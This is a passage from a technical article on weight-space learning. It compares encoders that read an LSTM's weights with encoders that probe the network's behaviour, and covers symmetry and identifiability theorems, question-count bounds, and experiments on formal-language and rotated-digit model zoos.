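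The known result for ReLU networks is weaker. For every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, Phuong and Lampert, in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and scaling. So no other symmetry applies to every network of such an architecture, but individual networks may still have others.

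The third step of the argument is that the arranged weights determine the function. These theorems show that, for generic networks of the kinds they cover, the function also determines the arranged weights, apart from numbering and signs. Two such networks of the same size therefore cannot compute exactly the same function by different algorithms. The theorems also imply that no description with fewer continuous parameters than such an architecture can cover all of its functions. If the same is true of LSTMs, a representation with 16 entries can work only because the networks in a zoo differ in far fewer ways than their weights allow.

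None of these theorems covers LSTMs, whose gates multiply one another's effects. The theorems also require two networks to agree on every real-valued input, whereas a formal-language network only ever receives six symbols and is trained on at most eleven different strings per language. Agreement on those strings constrains the weights much less than agreement on all inputs.

Farrugia-Roberts notes that the exceptions, networks with redundant neurons, are vanishingly rare among random weights, but that training may produce them if it favours simple solutions. If two tanh neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so outgoing weights of 3 and 1 give the same function as −10 and 14. The equivalent versions of such a network form a connected set, so one can move from any version to any other without changing the function. When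 half the neurons would be enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two versions.

Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, found large weight changes that preserve behaviour only approximately, and only on the task's inputs. He trained tanh networks to store a sequence of eight symbols and replay it. He then rewrote the recurrent matrix to separate its one-way influences from its eigenvalues, and deleted blocks of these influences. In one network with 72 hidden neurons, deleting one block left replay accuracy at 100%, while deleting another reduced it to about 64%. Networks trained to generate sine waves failed badly without the block corresponding to the harmless one. Dräger tested only a few small networks and no LSTMs, but his results show that the distance between two sets of weights can be a poor guide to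 how differently the networks behave. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) found a related mismatch among networks trained on the same task, where changing the task's complexity had opposite effects on how much their weights and their internal dynamics varied.

### Three ways to read all the weights

The simplest encoder that keeps the arrangement of the weights flattens them into one long list and feeds it to an ordinary feedforward network. In principle, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of the list, but it needs separate parameters for every position. In the 2024 paper's flattening encoder for formal languages, the first layer contains 98% of the 1.8 million parameters, and its size grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons in the network being encoded.

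A flattening encoder has no built-in information about which lists are equivalent. One remedy is to renumber the neurons at random during training, so that the encoder is trained on many versions of each network with the same label. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) introduced this technique in *Hyper-Representations* and tested it on 1,000 tiny networks that classify pictures of four Tetris shapes. They trained an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the weights from the representation. Random renumbering raised the $R^2$ of the reconstruction on unseen networks from 0.88 to 0.96. When they also trained the encoder to give similar representations to altered copies of a network, renumbering raised $R^2$ from 0.49 to 0.73. These networks have only 100 weights, which fits a design with five hidden neurons and no biases. Five neurons have 120 possible orders, so training could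 cover all of them, which is impossible with $7 \times 10^{70}$ orders.

Schürholt and colleagues also replaced the flat list with a sequence of neurons. Their encoder, which Herrmann and colleagues call the parameter transformer, treats each neuron's incoming weights and bias as one item and uses a transformer to combine information from all the items. In the Tetris experiment, an encoder of this kind reconstructed weights with an $R^2$ of 0.84, while a plain feedforward encoder scored 0. The feedforward encoder still predicted test accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.85, against 0.90 for the transformer, which is further evidence that predicting accuracy takes little information about how the weights are arranged. But the parameter transformer labels every item with its position, so its output can still change when the neurons are renumbered.

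The third method builds the symmetry into the encoder. Navon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues each proposed encoders of this type in 2023, and Herrmann and colleagues adapted the design to LSTMs under the name DWSNet (deep weight space network). The encoder's layers are equivariant, which means that renumbering the neurons in a layer's input renumbers its output in the same way and changes nothing else. A final step sums or averages over the neurons to make the result invariant, so renumbering doesn't affect it.

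The two-neuron networks from the XOR example are small enough to show this. Renumbering the neurons swaps the rows of their weight matrix $W$, while the columns stay in place because each input has a fixed meaning. Consider a layer that adds to each weight the total of its row and the total of its column:

$$L(W)_{jk} = W_{jk} + \sum_{k'} W_{jk'} + \sum_{j'} W_{j'k}.$$

Swapping the rows of $W$ swaps the row totals and leaves the column totals the same, so the rows of $L(W)$ swap too. This is still true after applying relu to each entry. Adding up each column of the result then gives two numbers that don't depend on the order of the rows of $W$.

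| Function | Rows of $W$ | Rows of $L(W)$ | Column totals after relu |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 1, 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (3, 3), (−3, −3) | 3, 3 |
| $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, −1), (1, −1) | (3, −3), (3, −3) | 6, 0 |
| $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (−1, 1), (−1, 1) | (−3, 3), (−3, 3) | 0, 6 |

One equivariant layer thus distinguishes all four functions and gives the same answer for both versions of XOR and both versions of the sum.

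A real DWSNet multiplies each total by a learned coefficient and stacks several such layers. For an LSTM, it combines each weight with totals over the other weights that share a neuron with it, including those in neighbouring matrices. It treats the candidate content and the three gates as four values at the same position, so they always move together. The number of coefficients doesn't depend on the network's width. Later work has made such layers easier to build and more general. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes a way to construct them automatically from a list of which rows and columns must move together. According to *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026), earlier encoders handled parts of a transformer but not the symmetries of a complete language model, where reordering the vocabulary affects both the first and last matrices.

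### The invariance test

The incomplete renumberings that left the layer-wise statistics unchanged were part of a comparison of encoders, in which Herrmann and colleagues also tried correct renumberings. For each change from $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$, they computed

$$\frac{\lVert E(\tilde\theta) - E(\theta)\rVert}{\lVert E(\psi) - E(\theta)\rVert},$$

where $\psi$ is the weights of an entirely different network. A value of 0 means that the representation didn't move, and a value near 1 means that it moved as far as it would for an unrelated network. The right result is 0 for correct renumberings only.

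| Encoder | Correct renumbering | Incorrect renumbering | Can express any function of the weights, according to the 2024 paper | Growth in parameters with $N$ hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | No change | No change | No | None |
| Flattening | Changes | Changes | Yes | $N^2$ |
| Parameter transformer | Changes | Changes | Yes | $N$ |
| DWSNet | No change | Changes | Yes | None |

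Only DWSNet passed the test. Its construction guarantees that it ignores correct renumberings, and training made it more sensitive to incorrect ones. Flattening and the parameter transformer showed no sign of invariance, even after Herrmann and colleagues trained both with random renumbering. The test didn't include sign flips, which DWSNet isn't built to ignore.

### What an invariant encoder can express

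The table's claim that DWSNet can express any function of the weights needs qualification. An invariant encoder can't express functions that depend on how the neurons are numbered, and DWSNet also can't distinguish some networks that are not renumberings of each other. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) constructed two such networks in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, a study of encoders for feedforward networks. Any DWSNet gives both the same output. In both networks, all the biases are zero and every neuron in one hidden layer connects to exactly two in the next, but the connections form a single ring in one network and two separate groups in the other. They proved that such failures disappear if the biases within each hidden layer are all different, which is nearly always true of networks stored at full precision. Heavy rounding of the weights makes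 equal biases more likely.

The two networks in this example compute the same function, $8\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, so the encoder misses nothing about their behaviour. The main theorem of Dayan and colleagues shows that this is no accident. Let $f_v$ be the function computed by a network with weights $v$, and let $\Psi$ assign a vector of numbers to each function. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an invariant encoder $\Phi$ with

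$$\sup_{v \in K}\left\lVert \Psi(f_v) - \Phi(v)\right\rVert < \varepsilon.$$

The theorem requires all the networks to share one feedforward architecture. Their weights must come from a closed and bounded set $K$, and the inputs must also lie in a closed and bounded set. $\Psi$ must be continuous, so a slight change in the function changes the value of $\Psi$ only slightly. The biases don't need to differ.

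The proof relies on an earlier result that a DWSNet can imitate running a network on any chosen input, so if two networks give different outputs for some input, some DWSNet can tell them apart. By a general theorem, this means DWSNets can also approximate $\Psi$. An encoder that only reads weights can therefore recover anything that depends continuously on the function, including a task label if the function determines it and networks for different tasks remain clearly distinct. The theorem doesn't cover LSTMs, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that the older proofs for DWSNets carry over to them, because each step of an LSTM is a fixed map from an input and a hidden state to an output and a new hidden state.

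The theorem shows that a suitable encoder exists, but not that training will find it. If the networks in a finite zoo all compute different functions, the theorem guarantees an encoder that reproduces any labels on that zoo, even random ones. Such an encoder could have memorised the zoo and be useless on new networks. Dayan and colleagues leave training and generalisation to future work.

An invariant encoder can also use differences that have nothing to do with the function. Dayan and colleagues compare a relu network whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 with a rescaled copy whose weights are $\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, which computes the same function for any $\lambda > 0$. A DWSNet that adds up the first-layer weights returns 1 for the original and $\lambda$ for the copy. An encoder may learn to rely on this difference in training if it happens to correlate with the task.

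Experiments confirm that an encoder's expressive power doesn't determine how well it learns. Dayan and colleagues proved that DWSNets and encoders called graph metanetworks can approximate the same functions. But in a test of editing the weights of networks that store pictures of digits to make the digits thicker, the mean squared error was 0.0229 for the DWSNet and 0.0196 for the graph metanetwork. In the 2024 experiments, DWSNet was worse at identifying tasks than the best encoders that run the network without seeing its weights.

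## Identifying a function by questioning it

An encoder that runs a network and uses only its outputs needs no special treatment of symmetries. A change to the weights that preserves the function leaves the output for every input unchanged, so the representation doesn't change either. This holds for renumbered neurons, for the redundant biases of the zoo's LSTMs, and for the sign flips that DWSNet doesn't ignore. The difficulty is choosing inputs whose outputs reveal how functions differ.

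### How a probing encoder works

Herrmann and colleagues took their simpler probing encoder from reinforcement learning, where researchers had described a controller by its outputs on a set of learned inputs. For recurrent networks, the inputs are sequences. The encoder uses the same probes for every network, and at each step $i$ it does the following:

1. A small feedforward network $E_I$ turns a learned vector $S_i$ into eight probing inputs, one for each of eight sequences that run in parallel.
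2. The LSTM under study processes these inputs, continuing each sequence from its previous hidden state, and returns eight outputs.
3. Another small network, $E_O$, condenses the eight outputs into one vector $o_i$.
4. A recurrent network $E_R$, which is itself an LSTM, takes in $o_i$ and updates its own state.

$E_R$ returns the representation after the last step. There are 22 steps for the formal languages and 51 for the digits. The 51 steps match the 49 tiles of an image plus a start and an end symbol.

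The interactive encoder differs only in where the probes come from. It replaces $S_i$ with the output of $E_R$ after the previous step:

$$\hat x_i = E_I(S_i) \quad \text{(fixed)}, \qquad \hat x_i = E_I\big(E_R(o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})\big) \quad \text{(interactive)}.$$

Each probe can depend on all the earlier outputs, so two networks that respond differently at step 3 may receive different inputs from step 4 onwards. Schmidhuber proposed a similar scheme in 2015 for extracting information from a network that models its environment. The two encoders are almost the same size. On the formal languages, the fixed encoder has 1,241,718 parameters and the interactive one has 1,235,830.

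Gradient descent trains all parts of the encoder together. The gradients pass back through the LSTM under study, whose own weights don't change. This works because the probes are vectors of real numbers, which training can adjust gradually. They needn't correspond to any of the language's symbols. The network must also be differentiable. For networks that aren't, Herrmann and colleagues suggest policy gradient methods, which learn by trial and error. The encoder's size depends only on the format of the network's inputs and outputs, not on the number of neurons in the network.

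### Finding a function on a known list

To find out how much interactive probing can help, Herrmann and colleagues analysed a simpler problem. A program called the interrogator has a list of $n$ distinct functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, each computed by a program that halts on every input. It also has a black box containing one of these functions, and it must identify that function with as few questions as possible. Each question consists of submitting an input and reading the output. Computing time is not counted.

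The interrogator never needs more than $n-1$ questions. It can prepare them from the list alone, starting with all $n$ functions in one group:

- If a group contains two or more functions, pick two of them. They differ on some input, and running both programs on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find it.
- Add that input to the questions. Split the group into the functions that give the same output as the first of the two and those that don't.
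- Repeat until every function is alone in its group.

Both parts of a split contain at least one function, so each question adds one group, and going from one group to $n$ takes $n-1$ questions. Together, the questions separate every pair of functions, so the black box's answers match only one function on the list. The interrogator chose all the questions before using the black box, so the bound holds for fixed questions as well as interactive ones.

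Some lists require all $n-1$ questions. Let

$$\xi_i(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = i, \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

On input 5, $\xi_5$ returns 0 and every other function returns 5. Each question therefore either identifies the function or eliminates one candidate, so in the worst case it takes $n-1$ questions to leave only one candidate, even if each question is chosen after seeing the earlier answers. If the functions are instead different constants, one question is enough.

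Interactive questions can help with lists between these extremes. If each question has at most $r$ possible answers, $k$ questions can distinguish at most $r^k$ functions, so any method needs at least $\log_r n$ questions to identify one of $n$ functions. With 216 functions and three possible answers per question, any method needs at least five questions, while the general upper bound is 215.

### Interactive questions about a language

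Herrmann and colleagues proved that the gap between fixed and interactive questions can be exponential, using languages like those in their zoo. Consider strings of the form

$$a^n\, b^{\,n+m}\, c^{\,n+m'}\, d^{\,n+m''},$$

where $n$ is at least 1 and each offset $m$, $m'$ and $m''$ is a whole number from 1 to 6. There are $6^3 = 216$ such languages, as many as in the zoo, whose offsets run from −3 to 2. The function for each language takes the beginning of a string and returns the letters that may come next. If no string in the language begins that way, it returns an empty answer.

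Suppose the offsets are 2, 1 and 3. The interrogator starts with *ab*, which fixes $n$ at 1, and then repeatedly appends the letter the black box returns. After *ab* and *abb* the answer is *b*, and after *abbb* it is *c*. The string eventually becomes *abbbccdddd*, after which the answer is empty. It has three *b*'s, two *c*'s and four *d*'s, and subtracting 1 from each count gives the offsets.

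Herrmann and colleagues put the maximum number of questions at $M(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of letters and $M$ is the number of values per offset. Here that is 18. The procedure can take 21 questions if followed literally, because the longest string has 22 letters and the first question covers two of them. Skipping questions whose answers are known in advance reduces the maximum to 15. For example, the answer to *ab* is always *b*, and after seven *b*'s the next letter must be *c*.

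An interrogator that finds each offset by binary search needs only seven questions. It first tries *a* followed by four *b*'s. If the answer is *c*, the first offset is 3. An answer of *b* means the offset is larger, an empty answer means it is smaller, and in either case one more question determines its value. The second offset also takes two questions, and the last takes three because its questions have only two possible answers.

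Fixed questions are much less efficient. A question gives information about the last offset only if it contains at least one *d* and has exactly the right numbers of *b*'s and *c*'s before it. Otherwise the answer is empty whatever the last offset is. The first two offsets have 36 possible combinations, and each needs its own questions about the *d*'s. Within a combination, the answer is *d* if more *d*'s must follow and empty if not, so each question only separates the larger values of the last offset from the smaller ones. Separating six values takes five such questions, so the total is $36 \times 5 = 180$ questions.

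The smallest complete set of fixed questions has 198, of which 180 are for the last offset. The paper's formula for all the offsets, $M^{k-1} - M^2$, gives only 180 because its sum omits the questions for the first two. If the last offset is 1, all 180 answers are empty, so these questions can't distinguish the 36 languages with that offset. Distinguishing them takes exactly 18 more questions, three for each value of the first offset.

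The count is also based on the assumption that a finished string and an invalid one both give an empty answer. The zoo's networks have an end symbol. If the function returns it after a finished string, questions about the *d*'s have three possible answers. Three questions per combination are then enough, and these 108 questions also reveal the first two offsets.

| Way of counting | Interactive questions that suffice | Fixed questions needed |
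|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper's formulas | 18 | 180 |
| Recount, finished strings give an empty answer | 7 | 198 |
| Recount, finished strings give an end symbol | 6 | 108 |

The details of the count don't affect the exponential gap. With ten letters and six values per offset, 54 interactive questions are enough, while the last offset alone requires about 8.4 million questions fixed in advance.

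Real LSTMs differ from these functions in two ways. First, they return an output after every symbol, so a single sequence provides answers for all of its prefixes. By the same reasoning as before, one interactive sequence is enough to identify the language, while a fixed set needs 36, far more than the eight that the encoder runs in parallel. Second, after an invalid string, an LSTM still outputs probabilities for the next symbol instead of an empty answer. These may carry information about the offsets, so a fixed encoder could do better than the count suggests. In the 2024 experiments, interactive probing had a clear advantage on the languages but not on the digits.

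An older example of the same gap comes from software testing, where testers sometimes need to work out which state a known finite-state machine started in by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. A sequence fixed in advance may have to be exponentially long in the number of states, whereas an interactive one, if any exists, needs at most quadratically many steps. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) uses interactive sequences to learn unknown machines faster. These sequences require a list of the possible states, so Frohme's algorithm builds that list as it goes.

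### Questions without a list

Without a list of candidates, no finite number of questions can identify an arbitrary black box, because the function might behave differently on an untried input. Frohme points out that testing whether a black box is equivalent to a proposed model is undecidable in general. But a neural network's architecture is known, so the function must be one that some setting of its $q$ parameters can produce.

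Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that for many architectures this restriction is enough. Their theorem covers networks whose output is an analytic function of the inputs and parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Networks built from tanh, sigmoid or sine functions qualify. For almost any choice of $2q+1$ probes $p_1, \dots, p_{2q+1}$, and for all parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

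$$f(p_j, \theta) = f(p_j, \theta') \text{ for every } j \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x, \theta) = f(x, \theta') \text{ for every } x.$$

The probes can be random, and a single set works for every network with that architecture.

The proof counts dimensions, starting with the $2q$-dimensional space of pairs of parameter settings. If two settings compute different functions, their outputs differ at almost every input. The pairs of this kind that a random probe fails to separate therefore form a set of at most $2q-1$ dimensions, and each further probe removes at least one more dimension. After $2q$ probes, only isolated pairs can be left, and the last probe separates those. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) gives the precise form of this argument as the Finite Witness Theorem.

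A single tanh neuron, $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, shows how answers can determine a function. It has two parameters, so the theorem guarantees that five probes are enough, but two will do. Let $y_1 = f(1)$ and $y_2 = f(2)$, and write $t = \tanh b$. Since $\tanh 2b = 2t/(1+t^2)$, dividing one answer by the other gives

$$\frac{y_2}{y_1} = \frac{2}{1+t^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t^2 = \frac{2y_1}{y_2} - 1.$$

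This determines $b$ up to its sign, and $a = y_1/t$ then follows. Reversing both signs gives the same function, so the answers determine everything except the familiar sign flip. (If $y_1$ is 0, the function is 0 everywhere.)

The same number appears in earlier work on dynamical systems. Sontag, in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, proved that $2r+1$ random experiments reveal everything that measurements could reveal about $r$ unknown parameters. One of his examples is a model of an enzyme and its messenger RNA with five parameters, so measuring the RNA at 11 random times is enough. He also showed that some systems need all $2r+1$ experiments, but that $r$ are enough to distinguish a typical parameter setting from others close to it. For neural networks, Sarangi and colleagues constructed sine networks for which whole regions of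 probe sets with $2q-2$ or fewer probes fail, so the general bound can be lowered by at most two.

An LSTM that processes sequences of a fixed length also meets the theorem's conditions, since it consists of sums, products, tanh functions and sigmoids. For a formal-language network with 13,766 parameters, the bound is 27,533 probes. These would be sequences of arbitrary real vectors, like the probes of the 2024 encoders, rather than strings of symbols. An interrogator who has a list of 216 possible functions needs far fewer questions, at most 215.

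### Why relu networks can escape any finite set of probes

No finite set of probes can identify every relu network. Sarangi and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input and three hidden neurons:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x - c + \varepsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - c) + \mathrm{relu}(x - c - \varepsilon).$$

All three terms are zero to the left of $c - \varepsilon$. At $c - \varepsilon$, the first neuron becomes active and the function starts to rise with slope 1. The second term changes the slope to −1 at $c$. The function returns to zero at $c + \varepsilon$, where the third term makes it flat again. The graph is a triangular hat of height $\varepsilon$ centred on $c$, and the function is zero everywhere else.

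Suppose the probes are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A hat centred on 0.6 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is zero at all five, and so is one with $\varepsilon = 0.08$. The two networks compute different functions, but none of these probes separates them. With more probes, the same problem arises for narrower hats. Choosing each probe based on earlier answers doesn't help either. If every answer is zero, the questioner has still tested only finitely many inputs, and a hat fits between them.

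An analytic function can't hide in this way, because if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere. In practice, though, a tanh network can come very close. The function

$$\tfrac12\tanh\big(1000(x - 0.55)\big) - \tfrac12\tanh\big(1000(x - 0.65)\big)$$

is almost exactly 1 at $x = 0.6$, but at $x = 0.5$ it is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the two terms before subtracting them and returns zero. The theorem assumes exact answers, so it gives no protection against narrow bumps like this one.

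Probes can still identify a relu network approximately. Suppose the probes come at random from some distribution of inputs, and both the inputs and the parameters are bounded. For a network with $L$ layers of weights and $H$ hidden neurons, Sarangi and colleagues showed that

$$N \geq \frac{6}{\varepsilon}\left(qL \log\frac{48eL(H+1)}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

probes are enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of the same architecture that gives the same answers on all the probes disagrees with the target on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate and no longer the height of a hat. A hat may still go undetected, but only if it covers few inputs.

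A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output has 661 parameters. For a network of this size, the formula gives about 17 million probes to guarantee at most 1% disagreement with 95% confidence. This is an upper bound, so a particular network may need far fewer.

### Recording the hidden activations

Anyone who runs a network from its weights can also record the activation of each hidden neuron. With these activations, the number of probes needed falls to one more than the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer. If the small network above used tanh throughout, identifying it from its outputs alone would take up to 1,323 probes by the general theorem, but 21 would be enough with the hidden activations.

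The reason is that hidden activations split the problem into separate layers. Let $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ be the values before and after layer $i$. Since tanh is invertible,

$$\tanh^{-1}(x_i) = W_i x_{i-1} + b_i,$$

and everything in this equation is known except the weights and biases. A neuron with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, and each probe supplies one linear equation for them. With 21 probes, the equations almost always have a unique solution. Sarangi and colleagues proved this for any activation function that is analytic, invertible and not a polynomial, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights. They also proved that in some networks no set of probes as small as the width of the widest layer is enough.

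They found a similar saving for attention layers, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. When a probe has only one token, attention puts all its weight on that token, so the output depends only on the matrices that transform the token's content. Longer probes then show how attention distributes its weight among tokens. For a stack of these layers with $d$-dimensional tokens and at most $h$ attention heads per layer, $d(2h+1)+1$ suitable probes are enough. The proof omits the feedforward and normalisation layers of a complete transformer.

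The theorems are useful even to someone who already has the weights, because they show that a modest number of hidden activations can contain all the information in the weights, in a form that may be easier to learn from. But hidden activations lack some of the invariance that outputs have automatically. Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron leaves the outputs unchanged but reverses the sign of that neuron's activations, and renumbering the neurons changes the order of their activations. An encoder that uses hidden activations also isn't purely functionalist, since it can distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways.

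#### HiddenProbe

Sarangi and colleagues built an encoder called HiddenProbe on this idea. It runs every network on the same learned probes, usually 128. For each hidden neuron, it collects the responses to all the probes into one vector. It treats the vectors from each layer as an unordered set, so renumbering the neurons has no effect. It then combines these vectors with the network's outputs to predict the property of interest. HiddenProbe has the same number of parameters as ProbeGen, which uses only the outputs.

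The first two rows of the table show the share of stored pictures that each method classified correctly. The last two show Kendall's τ for ranking small transformers by test accuracy, one group trained on handwritten digits and the other on news articles.

| Benchmark | Layer-wise statistics | Best encoder that only reads weights | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of digit picture | 39.8% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
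| Class of clothing picture | 41.8% | 80.8% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy of digit transformers | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Accuracy of news transformers | 0.841 | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

For the digit transformers, a τ of 0.920 means that HiddenProbe put 96% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for the statistics, so the statistics are again almost as good as the best method. This benchmark concerns how well the transformers perform, not which task they learned. On an augmented collection of networks that store colour photographs, an encoder that reads the weights did better than HiddenProbe, classifying 63.4% correctly against 60.6%.

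Hidden activations improved on ProbeGen by less than one percentage point for the digits and clothing, far less than the theoretical saving in probes might suggest. One likely reason is that recognising a picture takes much less information than identifying a function completely. The networks that store these pictures have roughly 1,200 parameters, so the general theorem would require about 2,400 output probes, yet ProbeGen identifies nearly all the digits with 128. Hidden activations helped more in ranking house-number classifiers by accuracy, raising τ from 0.873 with ProbeGen to 0.957.

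### From answers to a description

The theorems guarantee that different functions give different answers, but they don't provide a general method for recovering the function from its answers. Sarangi and colleagues also proved that for any property that depends continuously on the function, some feedforward network can predict the property as accurately as desired from $2q+1$ answers. This result doesn't show that training will find the right predictor, and neither does the theorem of Dayan and colleagues for encoders that read weights.

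Their reconstruction experiments show how hard the search can be. They tried to recover small networks by training a copy to match the recorded answers. For a tanh network with two hidden layers of four neurons, the copy became almost exact with hidden activations and enough probes. With outputs alone, the error fell much more slowly and remained substantially larger. For a relu network with a sawtooth-shaped function, training on the outputs failed altogether. A two-layer attention network was easier to recover, needing about 31 probes with outputs alone and nine with hidden activations.

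Even a perfect reconstruction would only produce another set of weights for the same function, and the questioner already had one. Naming the task requires a further step, from the function to a description. A predictor can learn that step from the labels in a model zoo, but an unfamiliar task has no labels.

Rare behaviour is harder still to detect. If a network behaves unusually on one input in a thousand, 128 random probes will all miss it with probability $0.999^{128}$, or about 88%. It takes about 3,000 probes to have a 95% chance of finding such an input. Learned probes can do better if the training networks misbehave on similar inputs, but otherwise nothing in training directs the probes towards those inputs.

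## An experiment with formal languages and rotated digits

Herrmann and colleagues compared four encoders that read a network's weights with two that run the network. They used two zoos of networks and assigned every network's task themselves. The networks in each zoo share the same architecture and training settings, and differ only in their task, random seed and how long they were trained.

### The two zoos

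Herrmann and colleagues built each zoo by training 1,000 LSTMs, each from random weights and on a randomly drawn task, for 20,000 steps with batches of 32 examples. They saved each network's weights at steps 0, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, so each zoo holds 9,000 sets of weights. With each set they stored 100 rollouts, which record the network's inputs and outputs as it ran.

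The language networks learn to predict the next letter in strings of $n$ *a*'s, then $n+m_b$ *b*'s, $n+m_c$ *c*'s and $n+m_d$ *d*'s, like those in the interrogator's problem. In the zoo, the three offsets run from −3 to 2, and $n$ is at most 10. For the offsets 1, −1 and 2, the three shortest strings are *abbddd*, *aabbbcdddd* and *aaabbbbccddddd*. To continue such a string correctly, a network has to keep track of the number of *a*'s and end each later run when its length differs from that number by the right offset. A network's accuracy is the share of the strings it generates that belong to its language. With 216 languages and 1,000 networks, each language has 4.6 networks on average.

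The digit networks classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All the images for a given network are rotated by the same angle, drawn at random for that network. The network receives each image as 49 tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, one per step, between a start and an end symbol. It predicts the digit after every tile. Training penalises errors in all the predictions, but the accuracy score counts only the last one.

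Each zoo is split into a training set, a validation set and an out-of-distribution test set, with no task shared between sets. For the digits, the out-of-distribution set covers angles from 312 to 360 degrees, and the other two sets cover angles from 0 to 311. For the languages, the out-of-distribution set contains those whose offsets are closest to zero, measured by $|m_b| + |m_c| + |m_d|$. These include $a^n b^n c^n d^n$.

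Neither test set is far from the training data. The held-out languages lie in the middle of the grid of possible offsets, so an encoder has never trained on (0, 0, 0), but it may well have trained on (0, 2, −3) and (−3, 0, 2). The test requires it to handle new combinations of familiar values. Since a rotation by 360 degrees is the same as no rotation, the held-out angles fill a 49-degree gap between two angles used in training.

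### Imitation as the measure of a representation

The encoders first learn without task labels. Herrmann and colleagues start from the idea that a representation should contain everything needed to imitate the network. They credit earlier reinforcement learning researchers with a very similar technique for learning representations of controllers from records of their behaviour.

The imitation is the job of the emulator, an LSTM with two layers of 256 hidden neurons, eight times as wide as the networks it imitates. It receives the 16-number representation once, together with the start symbol, and after that it gets the same inputs as the original network. The encoder $E_\phi$ and the emulator $A_\xi$ train together on the objective

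$$\text{average over networks and rollouts of}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}(\tilde y_t, y_t), \qquad \text{where } \tilde y_t = A_\xi(x_1, \dots, x_t; z) \text{ and } z = E_\phi(\theta).$$

A rollout consists of $T$ inputs $x_t$ and the outputs $y_t$ that the network with weights $\theta$ gave for them. The encoder turns $\theta$ into the vector $z$, and the emulator predicts $\tilde y_t$ from $z$ and the inputs so far. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from $y_t$, and training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ and $\xi$ to minimize the average loss. The target is always the network's own output, even when it is wrong, so a good emulator of a poor network makes the same mistakes. One emulator has to imitate every network in the zoo, and $z$ is its only direct information about which one to imitate.

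The outputs are probabilities for the next letter or for the ten digits. If the network gives option $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the emulator gives it $q_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

known as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is especially hard on an emulator that hedges. Suppose a network is 99% sure that the next letter is *b* and leaves 1% for *c*. An emulator that gives each letter 50% has a loss of 1.61. With $p$ and $q$ exchanged, as in the more common version of this measure, the loss would be only 0.64.

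For the languages, an emulator needs all three offsets to imitate well. It can count the *a*'s in its input, but that count alone doesn't determine where the *b*'s should stop. The string reveals $m_b$ only when the run of *b*'s ends, which is too late to predict that ending. The same is true of the other two offsets, so the vector has to supply all three. A digit emulator needs its vector less, because its inputs are tiles of an already rotated image, from which it may be able to infer the angle.

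### How well the emulators imitated the networks

The table gives the emulation loss on the validation networks, averaged over 15 random seeds for each encoder, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Encoder | Parameters (languages) | Loss, languages | Loss, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | 1,248,016 | 0.051 (0.050–0.053) | 0.039 (0.038–0.039) |
| Flattening | 1,797,264 | 0.045 (0.045–0.046) | 0.024 (0.024–0.024) |
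| Parameter transformer | 1,276,688 | 0.043 (0.042–0.044) | 0.067 (0.067–0.067) |
| DWSNet | 1,279,736 | 0.046 (0.046–0.046) | 0.024 (0.023–0.025) |
| Fixed probing | 1,241,718 | 0.023 (0.019–0.029) | 0.017 (0.016–0.017) |
| Interactive probing | 1,235,830 | 0.015 (0.008–0.022) | 0.017 (0.017–0.018) |

The encoders are within 4% of one another in size, except for the flattening encoder, which is at least 40% larger than the rest. Differences in capacity therefore can't explain why the probing encoders did best.

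On the languages, the layer-wise statistics had the highest loss, as expected from the argument about summary statistics. But the three encoders that receive every weight, and so keep the arrangement of the weights, reduced this loss by at most 16%, while fixed probing reduced it by 55% and interactive probing by 71%. The poor result for the statistics is therefore weak evidence that losing the arrangement mattered, since encoders that had the arrangement made little use of it. They may have needed more than a few thousand examples to learn how an LSTM's weights determine its behaviour, which a probing encoder doesn't have to learn because it runs the LSTM.

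On the digits, the arrangement of the weights helped much more. Flattening and DWSNet reduced the loss from 0.039 with the statistics to 0.024, more than two thirds of the way to the probing encoders' loss.

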